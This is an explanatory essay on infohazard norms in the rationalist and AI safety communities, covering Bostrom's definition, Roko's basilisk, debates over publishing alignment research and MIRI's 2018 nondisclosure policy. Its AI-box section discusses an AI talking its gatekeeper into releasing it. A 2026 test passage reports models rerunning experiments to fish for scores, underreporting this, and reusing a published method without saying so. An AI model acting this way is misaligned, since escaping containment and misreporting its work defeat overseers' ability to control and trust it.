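# Infohazard Norms in the Rationalist and AI Safety Communities, and MIRI's Nondisclosure Policy

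## What "infohazard" means and how the norm began

An information hazard, or infohazard, is the risk that true information will do harm if it spreads. Biosecurity researchers use the word for things like the genome of a lethal virus. Among people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence, it mostly means an idea that could help somebody build dangerous AI sooner. Since about 2010, many of them have thought such ideas should not be discussed openly. This norm developed on a few websites and mailing lists, and in 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made it formal policy.

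That institute is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, founded it in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). It took its present name in January 2013. Although MIRI became known for its caution, its stated purpose at its founding, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

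In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community blog about thinking clearly, whose members came to call themselves rationalists. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, grew out of the same community and got its name in 2012. Effective altruism is a related movement whose members try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money or careers. Many of them have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the top priorities. These groups overlap heavily, and in 2009 the institute described LessWrong as a key place for recruiting.

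People in all these places sort AI research into two kinds. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, and alignment research tries to make them pursue the aims their makers intend. The two are hard to separate in practice, since somebody who studies why a network picked up a bad habit may also find out how to make it learn anything faster. The alignment company Conjecture warned its staff in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) that ideas for raising capabilities "can arise while investigating alignment research directions". That is why alignment researchers, and not only engineers at large AI companies, came to worry about what they publish.

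### Bostrom's definition

The term comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. The journal version of *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes with spreading, or possibly spreading, "true information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition was already in the abstract of a draft dated 2009 (Bostrom, 2009).

The definition is very broad. It leaves out lies and mistakes, but it lets in any truth that hurts anybody, including truths that help somebody else just as much. Bostrom's own example is a job applicant who loses out because a rival knew more. A fugitive's whereabouts are an information hazard too, from the fugitive's point of view. Bostrom also declined to weigh the harms of information against its benefits, and said one would have to do that before drawing any conclusion about policy. So to call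 something an information hazard in his sense settles nothing about whether to keep quiet about it. (The former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor has objected that so roomy a word can hide a conflict of interest.)

Most of the paper is a catalogue, and the entries that matter most for AI concern how little has to leak before harm becomes possible. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea. Once a competent team knows that fission could power a bomb, it can work out the details, and a demonstration that a bomb is possible may be all the encouragement it needs. An attention hazard can come from pointing to information that has been in a public library for years. Someone who wants to do damage has to search through a huge number of possible methods, most of them poor, and anyone who points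 out a good one shortens the search.

But Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress a dangerous idea often backfire by drawing attention to it, just as discussing it does. An adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. He cited *Spycatcher*, a book he called "rather dull", which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### Harm to the knower, harm to everyone else

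Conjecture complained in 2022 that people were using "infohazard" for two different things. One is information that harms whoever hears it, so that they would rather not have heard it. The other is information that makes collective destruction more likely if it spreads or reaches the wrong people. Bostrom's definition covers both, so neither use is wrong, but people who have different ones in mind quickly misunderstand each other. The *Information Hazards* entry on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical alignment work, gives an example of each, an idea that causes people great mental harm and a formula for easy cold fusion in a garage.

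Several people have proposed new terms to fix this. In 2020 MichaelA's *What are information hazards?* noted that there was no established term for hazards that fall only on the knower, and proposed "knowledge hazards" among others. In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, posted on 15 July 2022, Yudkowsky instead wanted to keep "infohazard" for information about which a person would say "Don't tell me that", such as a spoiler for a novel. He wanted a different word for information like the DNA sequence of smallpox, which wouldn't hurt him to read but which he would much prefer nobody had. He first favoured "sociohazard", then came to like "outfohazard", a suggestion from the LessWrong user shminux. In a second edit he reported that his mind kept turning this into "exfohazard", "so I guess that's what the word should be".

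Yudkowsky coined the term, building on someone else's pun. *Can Knowledge Hurt You*, an introduction to the subject on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits him with it and also mentions a parallel term by a researcher named Sandberg, "external information hazards", which is less widely used.

"Exfohazard" has caught on unevenly. Two people later reviewed Yudkowsky's post. One had never heard the word and thought biodefense researchers should keep "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense, while the other reported using "exfohazard" a lot. The word did take hold in AI safety. Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, called basically all research on AI "potentially exfohazardous", and a commenter in *Publishing alignment research and infohazards* defined the word as "information that should not be leaked". The other half of Yudkowsky's proposal failed. People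 still use "infohazard" for both things, as Conjecture did two weeks after his post.

A good way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the hearer's consent settles the matter. Learning a method for training AI models faster does the learner no harm, and may well make them rich. The danger falls on everyone who has to live with whatever gets built sooner, and none of them agreed to it. Such a method is clearly an exfohazard, and Conjecture lists leaks of such methods first among its examples. Conjecture also says staff should not let outsiders know that the company is interested in a speed-up, even one that has already been published. This is an example of Bostrom's attention hazard.

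Unlike the training method, a thought experiment that gives some readers nightmares harms only the people who understand it, as long as they don't pass it on. A warning at the top of the page solves most of the problem, because readers can then decide whether to go on. Withholding the thought experiment from an adult who has read the warning and still wants to see it means protecting that adult from their own choice, which needs a different justification from withholding the training method.

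It is hard to classify a forecast of when AI will match or exceed people across most intellectual work, a milestone called artificial general intelligence (AGI). A forecast that AGI will arrive soon can frighten the person who hears it, so it may be a hazard to the knower. It might also persuade an investor or a government to join the race to build AGI, which would make it an exfohazard, but it may equally help people prepare. A date alone contains no method, and it matches nothing on Conjecture's list of examples, all of which involve code, theories or techniques. But if a forecaster expects AGI in five years because one particular approach is about to work, publishing the argument also publishes the approach. Anyone who calls a forecast an infohazard therefore has to say who it would harm and how.

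### The AI-box transcripts

Yudkowsky's habit of withholding information is older than this vocabulary. Around 2002 he kept running into the proposal that a very intelligent AI could be handled safely by keeping it on sealed hardware, letting it communicate only with its makers, and releasing it once they were convinced it was safe. He replied that an AI much smarter than people would talk its makers into letting it out. Others answered that they couldn't imagine any words that would persuade them to.

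Yudkowsky turned the dispute into a game, with rules set out on his AI-box page (2002). Two people talk in a private text channel for at least two hours. One plays the AI and the other the gatekeeper, who may decide beforehand to refuse, may answer illogically, and wins by never agreeing to release the AI. The AI player can't offer real money or trick the gatekeeper into typing the releasing words by accident. If the gatekeeper holds out, the AI player pays. Yudkowsky played the AI and was let out both times, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 with $10 at stake and against David McFadzean that July with $20 at stake.

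Nobody else knows how, because the rules forbid either player to reveal anything beyond the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky explained on the page that sceptics who read the transcript would say they wouldn't have fallen for that, but as long as they can't read it, "they can't argue themselves into believing it wouldn't happen to them". When a correspondent asked for the logs, Yudkowsky (2002) repeated the point in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* and added that he didn't want "anyone else to know the human root password". A root password gives full control of a computer, so the suggestion is that some sequence of words does the same to a person.

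These reasons are very different, since keeping sceptics from explaining the result away has nothing to do with hazards. It is a debating tactic, honest in so far as Yudkowsky announced it, but it also stops anyone from checking whether the persuasion depended on something peculiar to those two gatekeepers. Yudkowsky conceded that the results were "strictly anecdotal evidence". As a partial remedy, a reader named Hal Finney suggested letting outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everyone could at least see how firm the refusal had been.

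The root-password remark, if he meant it, describes an exfohazard, because anyone who learned the trick could use it on everybody else. It reads as at least half a joke. The later record doesn't support a literal reading either. RationalWiki's *AI-box experiment* lists five games in all and reports that he lost two of the last three, so his argument didn't work on every gatekeeper.

### Roko's basilisk

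In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that Yudkowsky deleted, along with the discussion under it. LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk* gives the fullest account of the post and reproduces parts of it and of Yudkowsky's reply.

The argument grew out of a puzzle in decision theory, the study of rational choice. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Suppose you are playing against an exact copy of yourself. You will both make the same move, so you will each get either $10 or $1, and cooperating looks clearly better. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, you should still defect, because your choice doesn't cause your copy's. Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, in which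 two players can cooperate if they know each other's reasoning well enough, even if they live at different times and never communicate.

Roko noticed that what works for promises might work for threats. Suppose Alice lives now and Bob is an AI that will exist later. If Alice knows exactly how Bob's program will behave, and it punishes people who didn't help create it, then the threat affects her today, before Bob exists. Roko then replaced Bob with a well-meaning AI built to act on what humanity would want on reflection. Such an AI would want to exist as early as possible, so it might have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about the dangers facing humanity and gave less than their entire disposable income to averting them. It would go after people who had thought about this argument, since they were best placed to model the AI.

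On this reasoning, reading the post itself puts you at risk, which is why it is called a "basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. David Langford had already used the basilisk to represent dangerous information in his 1988 story "BLIT", about an image that destroys the minds of people who see it. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind, though later accounts often mistakenly say he was trying to raise money.

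LessWrong's readers mostly rejected the argument, since punishing people for past decisions once the AI exists would use up resources and change nothing. Yudkowsky later added that the AI would do better to let people believe in the threat and never carry it out, and that no human knows enough about a future AI to be blackmailed this way, even if they tried to be.

His reaction at the time was less measured: he called Roko an idiot, partly in capital letters, and gave two reasons for banning the post. The first was that it might "give people horrible nightmares", which Roko had said someone at SIAI was already having. The second was that it might give distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on blackmail against people who thought about them in enough detail. Many outsiders took the second reason to mean that he believed the argument.

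In 2014, Yudkowsky denied this on Reddit. He wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko and had never thought the scenario correct as stated. He said he had worried that some unknown variant might get around the objections, and had seen no reason to leave the post up because no version offered any benefit to the people exposed to it. This account deserves some caution because he was explaining an embarrassing episode four years later, but his 2010 comment partly supports it. In that comment, he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try this knew the necessary detail, and said he wasn't sure he knew it himself. The comment shows that he was alarmed by a class of ideas but unsure whether any of them worked, which readers who saw only the capital letters would probably have missed.

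### What the ban did

The ban lasted several years, made the idea famous, and drew resentment early on. In December 2010 the user waitingforgodel announced in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* that for every post Yudkowsky censored, he would send emails promoting a law that he thought would make a bad outcome from AI more likely. He estimated that each round of emails would raise the risk of human extinction by 0.0001%. Another user calculated that this meant about 6,790 deaths per deletion, on average, and asked what blog post could be worth that.

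The replies are the best surviving evidence of how the basilisk affected people. Some had read it and wished they hadn't. One person who had missed it was glad of the ban and resented waitingforgodel for stirring things up. Others thought the argument was just silly. The ban was meant to protect readers, but it upset at least one of them. This person hadn't taken the post seriously when it appeared, and became distressed only after seeing that Yudkowsky had censored it and how seriously others were treating it. They still didn't find the argument convincing.

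Outside LessWrong, the deletion drew attention to the idea, much as in Bostrom's *Spycatcher* example. A few months later, an anonymous editor of RationalWiki, a site that often criticised LessWrong, wrote that LessWrong users really believed in an idea too horrible to mention. RationalWiki's coverage remained the main source for years because the people who could have corrected it were forbidden to discuss the idea on their own forum. In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk, and *Slate* ran an article calling it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. When Yudkowsky complained about RationalWiki's version that year, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *Today's xkcd* replied that he had little right to, having censored the discussion himself. The idea eventually became celebrity trivia, in pieces such as The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought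 experiment that brought them together*.

It is unclear how far this case generalises. Nonlinear, a group that helps start projects in effective altruism, compiled a digest of writing on information hazards that includes a good objection. People hear about the suppressions that failed but not the ones that worked, so they can't work out the failure rate from a list of famous failures. The basilisk case does show that deleting a post hundreds of people may already have read, while shouting at its author in public, is a bad way to hide it.

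The basilisk was also a hazard only to the knower. Both of Yudkowsky's reasons in 2010 concerned what might happen to people who read the post and thought about it. Nobody claimed that Roko had helped anyone build an AI sooner. The AI safety norm has a different basis. Conjecture wrote that the infohazards it cared about were those that "accelerate AGI timelines", meaning those that lead to AGI sooner. These are exfohazards, so the basilisk affair is weak evidence about how to handle them.

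Someone who keeps quiet about a basilisk can say that it's for the listener's own good. But a colleague who isn't told about a faster training method would usually be better off knowing it, and can't judge whether the silence was warranted without seeing the method.

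## The argument for keeping AI ideas private

The case for hiding a faster training method has to rest on what other people would do with it. People in AI safety often take that case for granted, and MIRI relied on something like it in 2018. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. Ideas about alignment can also raise capabilities.
2. Publishing an idea gets it to AI companies sooner than they would have had it anyway.
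3. Faster progress in capabilities leaves less time to solve alignment.
4. Silence costs less than a mistaken release, and the person keeping quiet can always change their mind later.

Tamsin Leake's 2024 post asking people to stop publishing ideas about AI is about the most extreme version of this argument. She wanted ideas and research results about AI to stay in private conversations between trusted alignment researchers, and LessWrong to go back to teaching people to reason well. She thought people should publish an idea only if it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, which she believed almost never happens. She granted that alignment would be harder to solve if researchers stopped talking in public, but still thought they should stop. She suggested that people who would find it hard to keep their research to themselves avoid thinking about AI at all and get into a video game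 instead.

Most commenters disagreed with her conclusion, and a LessWrong user called 307th had attacked a milder version of the norm the year before, in *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023). 307th distinguished between government rules that bind everyone, agreements between AI companies, and "individual withdrawal", where worried people each decline to do or publish things that might speed AI up. Withdrawal only affects people who already care about the risk. It can't stop AI and can at most delay it slightly, and 307th thought the downsides of nearly all such withdrawal outweighed the benefit of the delay.

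### Premise 1: alignment ideas can also raise capabilities

Leake argued that any design for an aligned AI is a few changes away from an unaligned one. She also argued that work making AI more understandable or more helpful is useful to anyone who wants to build AI, and that far more people are trying to build powerful AI than to build it safely. She suspected that alignment researchers, being more careful thinkers on average, already have more of the ideas they need, so a published insight helps the people trying to build powerful AI more.

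One commenter objected that at least ten times as many people work directly on capabilities as on safety. If safety researchers are equally skilled, capabilities would advance less than 10% faster even if all of them switched to capabilities research and tried as hard as they could. If not publishing slowed safety research by 50%, the accidental spillover from published safety work would have to be remarkably large to justify keeping that work private.

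Leake replied that sometimes it is. She gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they liked. She said RLHF let OpenAI turn a strange text predictor into a product that almost anyone could use. The commenter doubted the example, and thought safety-minded people had shortened timelines mostly by doing capabilities work on purpose. Another commenter pointed out that RLHF can make a model worse at some things, such as chess.

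I think the two sides mean different things by "capabilities". A model that plays worse chess but follows instructions can still bring AGI closer, because people pay for it and investors notice. Another commenter made roughly this point in Leake's defence, arguing that the danger comes from companies with strong reasons to build AGI, so research that makes AI more profitable can do harm even if it adds nothing to what models can do.

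The 50% figure was made up for the sake of argument, and the calculation compares a share of a small field with a share of a huge one. Cutting the time left before AGI by ten percent could matter a great deal. The calculation does show that Leake needs cases like RLHF to be fairly common, but she can't give more examples without advertising them. In a long reply to her post, one writer said that, as far as they could tell, few if any capabilities insights had come out of alignment work, and suggested that she could show any examples too dangerous to publish to a trusted third party, who could confirm that they existed.

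307th accepted the premise but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that researchers can't work out how to build an aligned general intelligence without learning something about how to build a general intelligence. Promising alignment work will therefore have implications for capabilities, and researchers who avoid anything with such implications will also avoid the work that might have succeeded.

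It is also hard to decide which ideas to keep private. Leake named some topics she thought were good to publish, mostly about what goals to give an AI rather than how to make it have them. Another commenter replied that even using the word "agency" in connection with AI helps capabilities. A critic asked whether the people building AI music generators were doing wrong, and then whether Judea Pearl (who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect), Alan Turing, or Charles Babbage should have kept quiet. The critic's complaint was that "could help capabilities" covers so much that people will draw the line wherever it suits them, not that caring about risk leads inevitably to smashing computers.

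The worry has persisted as the field has grown. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, the AI researcher wrote that he had become increasingly worried about Resolution, a well-funded organisation that plans to automate alignment research. He expected the plan to produce a lot of capabilities progress along the way.

### Premise 2: publishing brings ideas to AI companies sooner

A published idea speeds up AI progress only if somebody at an AI company notices it, believes it and gets it working, and the company wasn't about to think of it anyway. Machine learning researchers who replied to Leake thought this happens much less often than she supposed. One of them, who was sympathetic to being careful, said it is hard to come up with an idea that helps capabilities a lot, and then hard to get anyone to listen without a reputation for being right, because everybody already has a plan for AGI and is busy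 persuading everybody else. The researcher added that ideas are plentiful and that knowing which ones are correct is more valuable.

Another commenter argued that the history of deep learning is full of tricks that worked for reasons their inventors got wrong, and of ideas that seemed brilliant but turned out to be useless. In this commenter's view, people outside the leading companies can't see where the frontier is, so they overestimate how new their insights are. If they are too scared to test those insights, they never find out that most of them fail. The commenter did think that someone who has invented a trick that cuts the cost of training, and has checked it in experiments, should think again before publishing, but that it is difficult to end up with such a trick by accident.

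Leake had anticipated some of this. She argued that "already out there" is a matter of degree, and that if an idea is 85% of the way out, nobody should help it to 87%, because even a tiny push would be in the wrong direction.

A commenter on 307th's post gave a better reply. He argued that when you have an idea that would be a big deal if true, and that anyone building AGI would have to discover at some point, you can wait and keep thinking about it. If the idea is right, somebody else will eventually publish it, and then you can discuss it freely. He thought this clearly favored silence and said he reasoned this way all the time. He still preferred deciding case by case to any blanket rule, even though he found deciding that way stressful.

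The time gained by keeping an idea private does not grow as AI progress compounds, although the difference in capabilities does. Suppose capabilities double every year, and an idea makes AI systems 5% better overnight. Every later milestone then arrives about 26 days early (5% is about 0.07 of a doubling), no matter how long ago the idea came out. If the companies would have found the idea themselves six months later, then after six months they are back where they would have been, unless having it early also sped up their research in between.

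That last condition matters more now that AI systems do much of the research. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The fullest figures are in a Chinese news report on the post, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. To get these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude research how each was done, while separate copies of Claude graded the level of automation. Claude therefore estimated its own contribution, but the increase since February is large enough that the exact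 figure hardly matters.

If labour of this kind is plentiful, a company can test a stranger's suggestion that it would once have ignored. This weakens the objection that nobody listens to outsiders. But AI systems may now be able to come up with the ideas themselves, in which case an outsider's contribution would be worth very little.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reported a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. The group picked a training technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Its human inventors had published it too recently for the two models under test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to have seen it. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and was asked to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing baseline.

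Neither model came close to matching SDPO. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing when it wrote up the results.

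Other tests in 2026 had similar results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July, tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The AI company Prime Intellect had models compete to improve a training recipe and found large differences between them, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled ones already in the literature.

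On this evidence, one good human idea can still be worth more than thousands of dollars of automated searching, as premise 2 requires. But Epoch AI also tried newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, and Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after some bad results. Neither matched the original paper, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text. Owen and Bye concluded that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

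SDPO was also an unusually good idea. Its inventors had tested it and measured how well it worked, and Epoch AI selected it for that reason. A speculative LessWrong post about how minds might work usually has no such evidence behind it. The UK government's AI Security Institute noted in *Technical primer* (2026) that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If judgement is the scarce resource, then it matters most to be careful with evidence that a method works, or a hint from someone credible that it does. This supports Conjecture's rule against revealing interest in a published speed-up far better than it supports Leake's rule against publishing nearly anything.

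### Premise 3: faster capabilities leave less time for alignment

Having less time before AGI seems worse, and how much worse depends on the kind of alignment research left to do. A toy model popular with advocates of delay supposes that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at once, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 come in four pieces of 25 years each, which adding people cannot shorten because each step builds on the last. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish. Any discovery that brings AGI two years closer then leaves too little time, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

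In the same model, with AGI now 24 years off, publishing an idea is worthwhile only if it shortens every one of the four long pieces by at least a year, since a single late piece is enough to fail. Few ideas are that general, so on these numbers it is usually better to keep ideas private. The numbers are invented, though, and nobody knows whether alignment contains any 25-year pieces. Someone who thinks most of the work is divisible should worry much more that secrecy will slow down the people doing it.

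Critics of pausing AI reply that some periods are more useful for alignment research than others. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI to experiment on, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy on LessWrong and ran occasional toy experiments. On this view, the extra years before 2020 did little good, and the research improved because capabilities did. An advocate of silence can accept a good deal of this and still want to slow things down now, when there are capable systems to study. That answer works less well for someone like Leake, who wanted fewer people publishing the kind of experimental work that capable systems make possible.

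The time available may be shrinking quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an assessment of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR. METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing AI research probably explained most of the acceleration. AISI warned that speed-ups like this could happen faster than people can measure what models can do, assess the risks and develop safeguards. Under these conditions, a month of delay matters more than it did in 2023, but any one outsider is less able to cause or prevent it because most of the speed-up comes from inside the companies.

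307th complained that people had stopped asking whether the benefits of delay outweighed the drawbacks. The post describes a community whose concern had shifted from AI risk to AI timelines. 307th advised dropping the worry about timelines and asking only how to reduce the risk. The commenter who favored waiting thought this was confused, and on that point he was surely right. If shortening timelines is bad, it should count against an action even when some benefit outweighs it. Some actions shorten timelines slightly and improve safety a lot, others do the reverse, and people who ignore timelines can't tell which are which.

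### Kwa's diagram

Accepting all of this doesn't settle whether a particular research programme should go ahead in public. Thomas Kwa, who worked with MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, explained why in the dialogue *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). His diagram shows each research programme as an arrow, with capabilities on the horizontal axis and alignment progress on the vertical axis. One arrow is tiny, while another is long and slopes up and to the right, for a programme that makes a lot of progress on alignment but also helps capabilities a lot. Horizontal lines mark how much alignment progress is enough, with a low line if alignment is easy and a high one if it's hard.

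As a made-up example, suppose AGI arrives when capabilities reach 10 units. Each year, the long arrow adds 2 units each of alignment and capabilities, while the tiny arrow adds 0.5 units of alignment and 0.1 units of capabilities.

| | Alignment needs 6 units | Alignment needs 15 units |
|---|---|---|
| Long arrow | Done in 3 years, with capabilities at 6 | AGI arrives in year 5, with alignment at 10 |
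| Tiny arrow | Done in 12 years, with capabilities at 1.2 | Done in 30 years, with capabilities at 3 |

If alignment needs 6 units, the research programme represented by the long arrow is clearly better and its side effect on capabilities is acceptable, but if alignment needs 15, the same side effect kills everyone. Two people can therefore agree about all of the programme's effects on capabilities and still disagree about whether to publish, because they disagree about how hard alignment is. This probably explains why arguments about spillover so rarely settle anything. People who want ideas kept private tend to think alignment is very hard.

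The diagram leaves out everyone else, though. Spending thirty years on the tiny arrow only works if nobody builds AGI in the meantime, and as of 2026 that looks very unlikely. People who believe in the high line therefore need governments or an agreement between companies to stop or slow the rest of the world, because their own silence can't. 307th's distinction between the ways to slow AI down matters most for them.

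### Premise 4: silence costs less and is easier to reverse

Publishing an idea can't be undone, but someone who keeps it private can still publish it later. This is the simplest argument for caution, and it assumes that the information would do harm if everyone had it. MadHatter (2023) thought this unlikely, arguing in *My Mental Model of Infohazards* that nothing can be all that dangerous once literally everyone knows how it works, because every dangerous process has some step that limits its speed and that governments can regulate.

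Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, asked in the comments about specific cases, such as somebody finding an easy way to cause a deadly new pandemic with ordinary equipment. MadHatter proposed following the rule used in computer security, which is to tell the authorities privately, give them about 90 days, and then publish. Byrnes imagined taking the discovery to the CDC, the US public health agency. Its staff would answer that they had been working on pandemic defence for decades, wouldn't finish soon, and had no targeted way to regulate equipment that everybody owns. He asked what the point of publishing on day 91 would be. After further discussion, MadHatter settled on "90 days plus or minus a few decades", and later allowed that the original account might be missing something important.

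The 90-day rule suits software because the company responsible can fix the flaw in that time. There is no equivalent rule for problems that nobody knows how to fix, and one of Leake's defenders argued that AI is and will remain such a problem until people can reliably produce defences fast. But MadHatter's point about bottlenecks is stronger for AI than for viruses. Training the most advanced models takes enormous amounts of computing power, which a government could regulate. A secret that only a handful of companies could use is also a different problem from one that any lone fanatic could use. Byrnes answered this too, with the example of a misaligned AGI that runs on a consumer graphics card, which would remove the bottleneck if it is possible.

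Byrnes strongly favoured telling the public what dangerous research is and why they should care, but strongly opposed enabling millions of people to do it. Some writers on catastrophic risk turn this into a general rule that strategy should be public and technical detail private. They argue that someone who wants to cause a disaster needs the technical knowledge for just one, while people trying to prevent disasters need the whole list of possible ones, along with funding, public awareness and scrutiny from several disciplines.

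A biosecurity researcher objected that the general idea is sometimes most of the danger, because seeing that something could be misused is harder than the steps that follow. He also thought that in biology the people who need to know are few and easy to find, so it is nearly always enough to tell them privately. That second point doesn't carry over well to AI, where the people who need persuading include voters, legislators and thousands of engineers. Leake, who published her argument for secrecy, accepted about half of the rule, since she favoured posts that would help capabilities researchers realise what they were doing.

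One problem with the claim that silence is reversible is that information can become less useful while it is withheld. A commenter on the biosecurity exchange gave the example of the programming language C, which doesn't check whether a program is reading past the end of a list. This has caused security holes ever since. If somebody had foreseen the problem when C was new and persuaded its designers to fix it, the world would have been spared decades of insecure code that is now very hard to replace. Someone who saw it and kept quiet could still have spoken up later, but by then it wouldn't have helped much. Warnings and design ideas for AI could lose their usefulness in the same way if companies settle on an approach before hearing what is wrong with it.

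Secrecy also has ongoing drawbacks. 307th pointed out that withholding alignment research keeps it from the people building the most powerful systems, who would have to use it. Leake, however, expected OpenAI to turn any insight into faster progress towards disaster. Other commenters on her post added that newcomers can't establish themselves as researchers without publishing, that universities won't take up a field whose research they can't read, and that people who are afraid to say things soon become afraid to think them.

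Leake conceded that there was no infrastructure for sharing research privately, and her readers tried to design some. One proposed a forum where each post would be encrypted for a chosen list of readers. Another wanted posts that left a record of who had opened them, with an alarm if any account opened too many. The objections were practical: people lose their encryption keys, and a spy can take screenshots. One sceptic thought the problem insoluble, because a community big enough to compete with AI companies would be big enough to infiltrate, and one divided into small enough cells to stop leaks would be too dull to solve alignment. (The sceptic later softened this, having thought of the alarm.)

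### The unilateralist's curse

Even if everyone involved is sensible and well-meaning, it matters who decides. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called one reason for this the unilateralist's curse. If several people can each take an action alone, and each acts on their own judgement of what's best for everyone, someone will take the action more often than is good, because it happens whenever the most optimistic person favours it. Auctions have a similar problem, in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

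Suppose five researchers independently come across the same idea, and publishing it would do harm. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and anyone who thinks it's safe will post it. The idea stays private only if all five judge it correctly, and the chance of that is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. So there is about a 41% chance that someone posts it. With ten researchers, the chance rises to about 65%.

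Letting any of the five veto publication would keep almost all dangerous ideas private, but it would also block much of the group's harmless work. Suppose each member independently has a 10% chance of misjudging an idea. A dangerous idea gets published only if all five are wrong at once, a chance of 1 in 100,000. But there is only a 59% chance that nobody objects to a harmless idea, so the group withholds 41% of its harmless work.

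Whether it is worse to let anyone publish or to let anyone veto depends on how many ideas are dangerous and how dangerous they are. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas are harmful. If anyone can publish, about 4 harmful ideas get out. If anyone can veto, about 37 of the 90 harmless ones stay hidden. The veto is the better rule only if releasing one harmful idea does more damage than losing nine harmless ones. That is obviously true of a recipe for a pandemic, but hard to believe of the average post about how neural networks represent concepts.

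A majority vote does far better than either, because it goes wrong only if at least three of the five make the same mistake, which happens less than 1% of the time in either direction. People who take the curse seriously therefore advise asking several others before publishing and going along with what most of them think, even if you disagree. This depends on people following the advice, since a vote can't stop someone who is determined to post.

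It also works only if the five make their mistakes independently. People who have read the same posts and share the same friends tend to be wrong about the same things. If they always err together, each rule is wrong 10% of the time, and you learn nothing new by asking the other four.

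## MIRI's 2018 policy and its reasons

On 22 November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research to itself. A result would stay inside the organisation unless people there decided to release it, and one researcher's confidence that an idea was safe would no longer be enough to publish it. The announcement appeared in a long blog post, *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, which also served as an advertisement for software engineers. Several staff members wrote the post, which was published under the name of Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director. He warned that he was describing his beliefs, not trying to give an argument that would convince any rational person in his position.

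### The two research programmes

MIRI's older programme, agent foundations, dates from a 2014 research agenda. It concerns what good reasoning and decisions would look like for a system that is part of the world it reasons about. Standard theories place the decision-maker outside its environment, like a chess player looking down at a board. A real AI system would be smaller than the world it has to understand, would have to reason about itself, and might contain parts with conflicting goals. For years, MIRI knew how to use only a fairly unusual kind of mathematician on these problems.

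The newer programme involved writing software. In April 2017, in MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, staff announced some exploratory safety research and said they didn't know how far it overlapped with capabilities. By December, according to *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017), MIRI had hired its first engineers and wanted about ten more research staff within two years, most of them programmers. Soares described the programme in 2018 only in outline. Part of it was a search for new foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to gradient descent. Another part looked for pieces of thinking that people could see into as they happened, and a third put some of the deeper alignment problems into working code. The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and a MIRI researcher named Benya Fallenstein. (Two years later Soares reported that these directions had "largely failed", as *MIRI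 2020 updates and strategy* records.)

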